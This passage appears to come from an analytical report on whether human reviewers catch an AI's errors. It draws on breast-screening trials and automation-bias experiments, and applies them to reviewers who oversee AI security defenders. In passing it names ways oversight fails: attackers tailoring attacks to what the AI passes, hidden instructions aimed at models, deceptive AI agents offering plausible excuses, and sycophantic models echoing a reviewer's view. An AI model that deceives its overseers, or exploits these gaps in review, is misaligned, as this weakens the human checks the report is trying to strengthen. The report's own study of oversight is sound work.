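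Suppose an AI defender and an analyst examine the same 1,000 real threats on a company's network. The AI anchors on the scanner's severity label at the top of each record. The label is wrongly set to "low" on 200 threats, and the AI misses half of these. The analyst anchors on the computer involved, and tends to assume a threat is a false alarm if the same computer raised one that morning. That applies to 200 threats as well, and the analyst also misses half. Neither misses anything else.

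The AI and the analyst therefore each miss 100 threats, and they would score as equally biased on a test for anchoring. The number of the AI's misses that the analyst catches depends on how often the two cues occur together. In the table, the AI and the analyst are assumed to err independently when both cues are present.

| What misleads them | Threats that could mislead both | Missed by both | AI's misses the analyst catches |
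|---|---|---|---|
| Both rely on the severity label | 200 | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Different cues that occur together only by chance | 40 | 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Different cues that never occur together | 0 | 0 | 100 of 100 |

Identical bias scores wouldn't tell an organisation which row it was in, but a paired-error audit would.

An attacker could also combine the cues, for example by triggering a harmless alarm on a computer and then using an attack that the scanner rates as minor. If all 1,000 threats carried both cues, the AI would miss 500, and the analyst would catch only 250 of those. Different biases therefore protect better against accidents than against an attacker who has studied both the AI and the analyst.

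### Which misses people and models are likely to share

People and models are most likely to miss the same errors when the misleading cue is part of the item itself and both interpret it the same way. Believability is one such cue, which may be why Lampinen and colleagues found that people and models struggled with the same arguments. Other examples are a fraudulent invoice that resembles hundreds of genuine ones, unsafe code in a widely copied style, a false claim that many people believe, and an AI agent's plausible excuse for an action it shouldn't have taken. Checkers who learned what is normal from the same examples would see nothing wrong with these items.

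A person and an AI are less likely to make the same error when the AI fails because of something a person ignores or never encounters, such as variable names, the order of facts, an answer label or a hidden instruction. The same is true when the person fails because of something outside the item being reviewed. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were associated with self-reported major errors, and a tired doctor's lapses have no obvious connection with a model's. In both cases, the person still has to examine the original material.

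Many of the errors that only models make are also the easiest to find without a person. A program can rename the variables, shuffle the facts or reverse the question, run the model again and flag any item on which the answer changes. It can also check whether a reference exists. No similar check exposes a conventional-looking threat, because the model will give the same wrong answer every time. As developers add automated checks, a growing share of the misses left for human reviewers may be plausible ones, which people are also likely to overlook.

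## What breast-screening trials show about radiologists and AI

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on how often specialists catch what an AI misses. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every year or two. Only about five to seven in every 1,000 women have cancer, so radiologists spend nearly all their time on healthy breasts, much as a reviewer who checks an AI defender's decisions spends it on harmless items. The programmes are still large enough to find hundreds of cancers. Researchers can also usually find out which women had cancer, because doctors take tissue samples from suspicious areas, and a cancer that everyone missed will often grow until it causes symptoms.

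European programmes normally use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Difficult cases may go to a consensus meeting of radiologists. A *recall* is a request for the woman to return for more tests. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due. The number of interval cancers is the closest thing to a count of missed cancers, but it includes tumours that weren't visible or didn't yet exist at the time of screening. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

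### A trial in which radiologists read every scan

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read each examination before switching on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

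*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer results were published a year later in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The interval cancer counts in the table are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

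| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help these women. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers, so it rises even when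 the extra cancers are slow-growing.

In MASAI, the AI with one or two radiologists did at least as well as two radiologists without it. But at least one radiologist read every examination, so this comparison doesn't show how many cancers the AI would have missed alone. Lång and colleagues partly answer that question for the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
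|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The six cancers in the first row are the clearest examples of radiologists catching what the AI missed, because the AI gave these women low scores and marked nothing on their mammograms. The 30 in the second row are harder to classify, because the AI scored them too low to call for a second reader but may have shown the first reader where to look. Radiologists may also have found some of these 36 cancers because the women reported symptoms. Among examinations scoring 1 to 9, radiologists made 114 of their 440 recalls because a woman had reported a symptom such as a lump, information the AI did not have.

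To calculate a catch rate from the six cancers, we would also need to know how many women with low scores later developed interval cancers. The rate might have been higher if the radiologists hadn't seen the scores. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, and expected them to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and overlook fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Because the false-alarm rate didn't change, they concluded that seeing the AI's output had not caused a harmful bias. But a radiologist who reads less carefully when the score is low will miss more of the cancers that the AI missed, without raising more false alarms.

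The radiologists often overruled the AI's alarms. They had instructions to recall women whose examinations were among the 1% that the AI rated most suspicious, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Overall, they recalled 2.1% of women, while the AI gave its top score to 7.2%. Their main visible contribution was therefore rejecting false alarms, which is valuable but does not detect additional cancers.

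### Scans that the AI called normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. After adjusting for who read the examinations and what the AI had predicted, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative difference of 17.6%. Recall rates were similar.

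The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have found some of them. Here the AI caught what a radiologist had missed. Because the radiologist had already made an independent judgement before seeing the alert, it could lead them to add a detection but not to drop one. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can establish how many of those women had cancer.

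Any cancer in an examination that the AI tagged normal is one that the AI missed. The AI also processed the control group's examinations, but the radiologists reported those without using the software.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
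| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

If the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, it would have found about 36 instead of 20. One possible reason is that radiologists deferred to the software. Those using it spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert. But straightforward scans take less time anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

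Other figures in the table count against deference. Radiologists who trusted the tag should have referred fewer of these women for discussion and recalled fewer, but both numbers were slightly higher in the AI group. In 59% of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two readers used the software, so the other could not see the tag. Deference could still have contributed if radiologists looked less carefully and recalled the wrong women.

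The readers' choice of software could also explain the gap. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Comparing only the tagged examinations removes much of that bias. But for part of the study the AI software couldn't enlarge all four images of the breasts at once, which is useful when something looks wrong. A radiologist who noticed a suspicious spot on a tagged scan might have switched programs to examine it, and any cancer would then have counted towards the control group if the other reader wasn't using the AI either. Chance is a third possible explanation, since by our calculation the difference is only borderline statistically significant.

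Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the AI group's tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when people read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Radiologists found one cancer for about every 7,700 women and every 95 recalls among the tagged examinations, compared with one for every 64 women and every six recalls among the rest.

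These figures support the sceptics' claim that checking what a good AI has passed yields little. But they apply only to the examinations on which this AI was most confident. Radiologists would still have read the other 41%, including those the AI did not classify. Neither version of the calculation includes cancers that the AI tagged as normal and both radiologists missed.

### When radiologists can't see the AI's answer

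A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), used something close to blind parallel review. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's output, and the AI, Transpara, read the same images separately. Anything that one of the three readers flagged went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's findings. The study found 115 cancers.

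| | At least one radiologist flagged it | Neither radiologist flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged it** | 92 | 10 |
| **AI did not flag it** | 13 | Not yet known |

The radiologists caught all 13 of the AI's known misses, but the study couldn't include cancers that everyone missed, because women whom neither the two radiologists nor the AI flagged had no further tests. In the German screening programme between 2011 and 2016, screening detected about 70% of cancers. If the two radiologists also detected 70%, they missed about 45 cancers besides the 105 they found. The AI caught ten of those 45, which would leave about 35 that everyone missed. The radiologists would then have caught 13 of the AI's 48 misses, or 27%. This estimate is rough, partly because some of those 35 cancers would have been invisible on the mammogram.

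Even among the known cancers, a single radiologist did worse than the pair. The average radiologist caught about 65% of the AI's 13 known misses, compared with 76% of all 115 cancers. The 65% also overstates how well a single radiologist does. Each of the 13 had been caught by at least one of the two readers, so an average reader could hardly have scored much below half.

Lehnen and colleagues also compared different combinations of readers. The table counts known cancers only, and the figures for one radiologist are averages.

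| Who reads | Cancers found | Sent to consensus | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| AI and one radiologist | 110 or 111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| AI and two radiologists | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI would find eight or nine more cancers, and adding a second would find four or five more. Together, the two radiologists would find 13 more cancers and add 414 recalls, or about 32 recalls for each extra cancer. Adding the AI to two radiologists adds about 15 recalls per extra cancer. The AI's number of recalls is low partly because people at the consensus meeting dismissed about two-thirds of the examinations the AI flagged.

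One of the 13 misses depended on how detections were scored. The AI gave a woman its top score because of something in her right breast, but her cancer was in the left, and the AI flagged nothing there. Lehnen and colleagues counted this as a miss, whereas a simple count of flagged women would have counted it as a detection.

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study of about 55,600 women, also hid the AI's findings from radiologists during the first reading. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials* that the AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI alone did no worse than two radiologists, and the AI with two radiologists found the most cancers. As in the German study, radiologists added detections to those the AI made alone.

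### Counting the cancers that everyone missed

Two retrospective studies included cancers that both radiologists and AI missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 949 cancers that two radiologists had found at screening between 2010 and 2018 and 305 interval cancers. An AI later scored the original mammograms and gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers found at screening and 40.0% of the interval cancers.

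Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 454 women in South Korea who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other (*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*). These women often had ultrasound as well as mammograms, so doctors could use ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or a physical examination to find cancers that the radiologists had not reported on the mammogram. The researchers compared the radiologists' original reports with the output of an AI that analysed the same images later. In both countries, the radiologists had judged the mammograms without seeing this AI's output. We calculated the Norwegian counts below from the published percentages.

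| | Norway | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 880 | 205 |
| Found by the AI only | 122 | 66 |
| Found by radiologists only | 69 | 38 |
| Found by neither | 183 | 145 |
| Radiologists' sensitivity | 76% | 53.5% |
| Share of the AI's misses that radiologists caught | 27% | 21% |
| Shared misses expected if independent | 61 | 85 |

In both studies, radiologists caught far fewer of the AI's misses than expected from their overall sensitivity. The coincident-failure ratio, which is 1 when errors are independent, was about 3.0 in Norway and 1.7 in South Korea. Among the Norwegian women with the densest breasts, the AI gave its top score to every cancer the radiologists found, so they caught none of the cancers it missed.

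This overlap probably arose because many of these cancers left no visible sign on the mammogram. Deference can't explain it. When a Korean woman's cancer wasn't visible on a mammogram, Jung and colleagues used her most recent mammogram from the previous 12 months. About 80% of the women in the study had dense breast tissue, in which tumours are harder to see. The Norwegian interval cancers must also include tumours that were invisible or hadn't yet formed at screening.

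An invisible cancer is an extreme case of one that is hard for both radiologists and AI to detect, and a modest change in the number of invisible cancers can greatly change the catch rate. We don't know how many of the 145 cancers that both missed in the Korean study were invisible, so the table shows the catch rate for visible cancers under three assumptions about that number.

| Shared misses that were invisible | Visible cancers the AI missed | Share of these that radiologists caught | Radiologists' sensitivity for all visible cancers |
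|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 145 | 183 | 21% | 54% |
| 75 of 145 | 108 | 35% | 64% |
| 133 of 145 | 50 | 76% | 76% |

In the last row, the two rates match, so the radiologists' errors and the AI's would be independent, excluding the cancers that nobody could have seen. The study's counts fit all three rows, so we can't tell from them how similarly radiologists and the AI judge what is visible.

The low figures of 21% and 27% are still the relevant ones for a hospital deciding whether radiologists should check an AI's work, because some of the cancers the AI misses are invisible on a mammogram, and better radiologists would not see them either. The Korean doctors used other kinds of evidence to find the cancers that mammography had missed. This suggests that an ultrasound scan may sometimes be a better second check than another person looking at the same image.

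### Which cancers each side misses

If radiologists and AI are to complement each other, the visible cancers that one misses should look different from those the other misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in 26 cancers on which an AI and earlier human readers had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 that at least one reader had flagged, and it had flagged the other 11, which at least one reader had missed. Fourteen radiologists then described all the images.

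The cancers that the AI missed were much smaller than those that people missed, with a median size of 9 mm compared with 21 mm. Radiologists also rated them very likely to be malignant less often, in 19.5% of assessments compared with 32.5%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. So the AI's misses were mostly faint, and a radiologist who caught one might well miss the next. The cancers that people missed included more that looked obvious once pointed out, which suggests lapses of attention. But the radiologists often disagreed about the same image, and 26 cancers are too few to establish a general pattern.

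An older Swedish study, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, gives a different picture of what AI misses. An AI gave seven cancers a score of 5 or less out of 10, and a panel of radiologists judged six of them clearly visible. But radiologists had found all seven at screening, so the study left out any low-scoring cancers too faint for them to notice.

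The AI and the radiologists differed partly in the types of cancer they found. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and all nine were of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI detected 13 of the 14 lobular cancers, which are often subtle on a mammogram, while the average radiologist detected seven. Of the 13 cancers that people caught and the AI missed, four were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors doctors commonly target with drugs.

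Those four cancers could matter more to patients than the ten that only the AI found, so counting detections may understate what the radiologists contributed. But they don't show that AI is generally poor at finding triple-negative cancer. The same AI detected eight of the 12 triple-negative cancers in the study, compared with ten or 11 for the average radiologist, a difference that could be due to chance. In MASAI, screening detected 16 triple-negative cancers in the group with AI and six in the group without it.

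Developers can also train an AI on people's mistakes. Lång and colleagues report that Transpara's training data included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. This should make the AI better at finding cancers that radiologists overlook, but it doesn't help radiologists notice the ones the AI misses. As the AI improves, there may be fewer cancers left for a second radiologist to add.

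### From tumours to attackers

Radiologists are better placed to catch an AI's misses than many other overseers. Most radiologists in MASAI read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year. They knew what they were looking for and could learn from the test results of women they recalled. A person reviewing the actions of AI agents may see many kinds of harm only once and never find out what they overlooked. The AI systems in these trials were also specialised image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about mistakes that language models pick up from human writing.

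The most important difference between breast screening and computer security is that attackers can adapt to the AI and tumours can't. In PRAIM's simulation, skipping the examinations tagged normal would have missed few cancers because cancers were rare among them. An intruder who discovered that nobody reviews what the AI confidently passes would try to design an attack that it would pass. The simulation is therefore poor evidence for skipping human review in computer security, even if the AI there were equally accurate on past attacks.

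Deliberate hiding could make human review either more or less useful than it is in screening. A person is unlikely to fall for a trick that works only on models, such as the hidden instructions described earlier. But if an attacker copies ordinary activity closely enough, a reviewer with the same data as the AI will probably miss it too, just as a radiologist would miss a cancer that doesn't show on a mammogram. A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, which is how Gommers and colleagues could count 82 interval cancers in the AI group, but a successful spy or a deceptive AI agent may never be discovered.

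## What happens to human judgement once the AI's answer is visible

Radiologists who read mammograms without the AI's findings caught some of the cancers it missed. Many organisations still show reviewers the AI's answer, because doing so saves time and the answer is usually right. This risks automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error.

People sometimes act on a wrong alert. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. People may also assume that nothing is wrong when the machine raises no alert, which is the error that matters when an AI defender misses something.

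### Cancers the AI didn't mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured this second error directly. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with an AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the AI had misread.

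| What the AI did | Cases | What the researchers measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Raised a false alarm | 14 | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The first row shows the conditional catch rate before and after the readers could see the AI's output. It fell by 32 percentage points from 71%, so a typical reader went from catching about ten of the 14 cancers to catching five or six. The starting rate is far above the 27% in the Norwegian data, but two-thirds of the women in this test set had cancer.

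On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who take this as a sign that readers searched less. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers caught nearly 50% fewer of these cancers with AI. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

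The second row is harder to explain as deference. If readers had been copying the AI, they would have raised more false alarms where it did, but they raised fewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, none scoring above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

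Another possibility is that readers became more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if they didn't defer to the AI. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study can't rule this out. The AI was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Radiologists who use a more reliable system every day might trust it more than these readers did.

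An earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that AI made radiologists better at detecting cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, compared with 11.1% without it, and they spent longer looking at the tumours, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*. A narrower search helps when the AI marks the right place, but it makes a tumour elsewhere easier to miss. Narrower searching could also help explain why radiologists in PRAIM found fewer cancers among examinations tagged normal when they used the software.

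### Why people follow the AI

People anchor on suggestions from other people as well as from machines. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the two by changing only the stated source of a mark. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. About half were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an AI had. The work had either four of its five answers correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, or only one correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The materials stated which answers were correct, and teachers only had to work out the mark.

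When teachers were shown a 5, which was too harsh, their own marks ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. The study's regression put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, although the raw averages differ by only 14%. When the mark shown was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

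Even when the mark carried a colleague's name, the gap was almost half the size of the original three-point error. Much of this may be ordinary anchoring, though the experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a 5. The AI label made teachers' corrections moderately worse, but only when the mark was too harsh. Teachers corrected an overly generous mark about equally well under either label, and that error is closer to an AI defender's miss because both overlook faults.

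Agreeing with an AI is also less work than correcting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, and some also had to type the correct value whenever they flagged one. This small extra step led them to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures.

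Many security and safety teams have a similar imbalance, because clearing an item takes one click and raising an alarm means writing a report. Verification itself can also take a lot of work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. Reviewers may therefore be most likely to follow the AI on the threats that take longest to investigate.

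People also learn to trust a system that has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues relied on this tendency. They told 27 radiologists that an AI had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms, on the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, but the researchers had made up the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

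| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

People may keep trusting an AI after seeing evidence that it is wrong. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute's *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians had information that contradicted an AI's classifications but did not use it to override them. In one of the two experiments, they also failed to notice that the treatment they were giving had no effect. Security reviewers usually get much less feedback than these physicians did.

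A fourth explanation is that reviewers feel less responsible when a machine has already given an answer. The evidence is weaker here. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers how able and responsible the original grader seemed, and concluded that these perceptions accounted for over half of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the AI lower than the human colleague on average, which is hard to reconcile with their following it because they thought it more capable. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

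### Bad advice compared with good advice or no advice

One of the most worrying results comes from a trial of physicians trained to use AI critically. Qazi and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and the preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

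Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed group contained errors. If those three caused the whole loss, scores on them fell by about 28 points for diagnostic reasoning and 37 points for the leading diagnosis.

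However, this trial compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice. Suppose a physician would be right 70% of the time alone and 90% of the time with good advice, and ignores all bad advice. That physician would still score 20 points lower on the cases with bad advice, without having deferred to any of it. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not how far they fell below their unaided performance. The table from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation.

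To tell whether seeing an AI's answer makes people miss errors they would otherwise catch, researchers need to know how people perform without it. Taib and colleagues made this comparison and found a large loss. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level. The loss isn't inevitable, since people shown GPT-5-mini's two best answers were about as good at correcting its errors as before. But in most of these comparisons, people did worse when shown a wrong answer than when shown no answer.

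### When people give the AI too little weight

People don't always defer to the AI. Psychologists call the tendency to distrust a machine's judgement and prefer a person's *algorithm aversion*. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms were better than people overall.

Specialists can also give an AI too little weight without being hostile to it. In a chest X-ray study that Rajpurkar described at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, radiologists gave the AI too little weight even though it outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of separating diseased from healthy patients. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist wasn't, and its uncertain suggestions made radiologists worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed letting the AI read the cases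 it is confident about and showing its output to radiologists only when they are unsure. That might well raise accuracy, but nobody would then check for disease that the AI had confidently missed.

A reviewer who ignores the AI keeps their independence but may also reject its correct alerts. How much those rejections matter depends on who makes the final decision. In the first section's example, the AI flags 900 of 1,000 threats and the person detects 70% of all threats independently. The table adds a reviewer who sees the AI's answer, accepts 95% of its correct alerts and, like Taib and colleagues' readers, catches 39% of its misses.

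| Arrangement | Threats the AI flagged (900) | Threats the AI missed (100) | Total acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides and ignores the AI | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| The reviewer decides and mostly follows the AI | 855 | 39 | 894 |
| The organisation acts on a report from either, and the reviewer can't see the AI's answer | 900 | 70 | 970 |

From the first row to the second, the share of threats the reviewer detects rises from 70% to 89%, but the number of AI misses they catch falls by almost half. The total in the second row is slightly below the 900 threats the AI would have found with nobody checking it. A manager who looked only at the reviewer's sensitivity would wrongly conclude that showing them the AI's answer had been a great success.

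The arrangement in the third row finds the most threats because a sceptical reviewer can't cancel a correct alert. It also produces the most false alarms, which someone has to investigate. If that person can see both answers, they may defer to the AI.

### Judging before seeing the answer

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested the order in a randomised trial of 70 clinicians. 27 saw the AI's analysis first, and 43 gave their own answers before seeing it and then revised them. The two groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly, although the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

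That is weak evidence against judging first, because the AI alone scored about as well as any group in the trial, so following it was usually wise. Clinicians who had already committed to an answer may have been slower to adopt a better one, but the same reluctance would be useful when the AI had missed something. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how judging first affects the conditional catch rate.

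Recording an answer first also does little good if reviewers can then abandon it. After clinicians in the second group saw the AI's output, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. That was worthwhile for diagnosis. For threat detection, an organisation could let reviewers add alarms after seeing the AI's output but require someone else's approval to withdraw an earlier one, so that reviewers who change their minds can't discard their unaided detections alone.

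The AI's answer also needs protecting from the person's influence. As the first section described, the model in this trial repeated the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second. Its recommended next steps also matched the clinician's completely in 52% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. Everett and colleagues connect this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can encourage. If a model reads an analyst's "probably harmless" note before it examines a file, it may no longer provide an independent check.

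Asking people to reflect may not be enough by itself. *Cognitive forcing* teaches clinicians to stop and question their first diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which it failed to reduce diagnostic error among medical students. That trial was about people's own first impressions, not an AI's advice, so it doesn't show that hiding the AI's answer would fail. It does suggest that an organisation should control what reviewers see instead of relying on them to correct for it afterwards.

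Blind review may also be less independent when reviewers use the AI every day than when they have never used it, because they may have already picked up its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was consistently wrong about samples with one mix of dark and light cells. People who had its help made errors on those samples and almost none on the others, and they kept making the same errors after the help was removed.

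### Warnings and training

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three later experiments with a similar task. In the first, people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its errors than people told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. In the second, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. 93% of the people who were warned said they had noticed mistakes by the AI, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't.

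The third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) is the most useful for judging oversight because it included people who worked without the AI. The warning reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than people who had no help. People were about as likely to follow the AI when it overlooked the fictional disease as when it wrongly reported it. The task was easy and the participants weren't doctors, which limits how far these results apply to professional reviewers.

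Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training, but bad advice still misled some of them. Every participant took the training, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it.

More specific warnings may work better. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in AI to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without extra cues. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. The cues showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated each recommendation's accuracy as red, amber or green. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

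The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the physicians were getting advice from additional checkers about where to look, as well as a reminder to be careful. That can work well when the other models notice the error. But models often fail on the same items, and if all three missed a threat, the green light would falsely reassure the reviewer. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the trial doesn't test how often the other models would share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own.

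### Explanations

Showing reviewers what influenced an AI's answer may help them reject bad advice, but some bad advice still misleads them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. With heatmaps, the rate of automation bias among the least experienced radiologists fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. About one in five of the altered cases still misled the radiologists overall, and about one in six misled the most experienced.

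The study had only two radiologists at each level of experience, and everyone saw the heatmaps last, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Other studies are less encouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from explanations, and raters in Jain and colleagues' study relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

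The difference may depend on whether an explanation gives people something they can check. The search results and quotations in Jain and colleagues' study helped people judge a claim for themselves, whereas the AI's reasoning was mainly an argument for its verdict. An AI defender can explain an alert by pointing to the suspicious item, but when it misses a threat, it has nothing to point to. A list of what it examined and what it skipped would then be more useful to the reviewer than an argument that everything is fine.

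### Planted errors, pay and accountability

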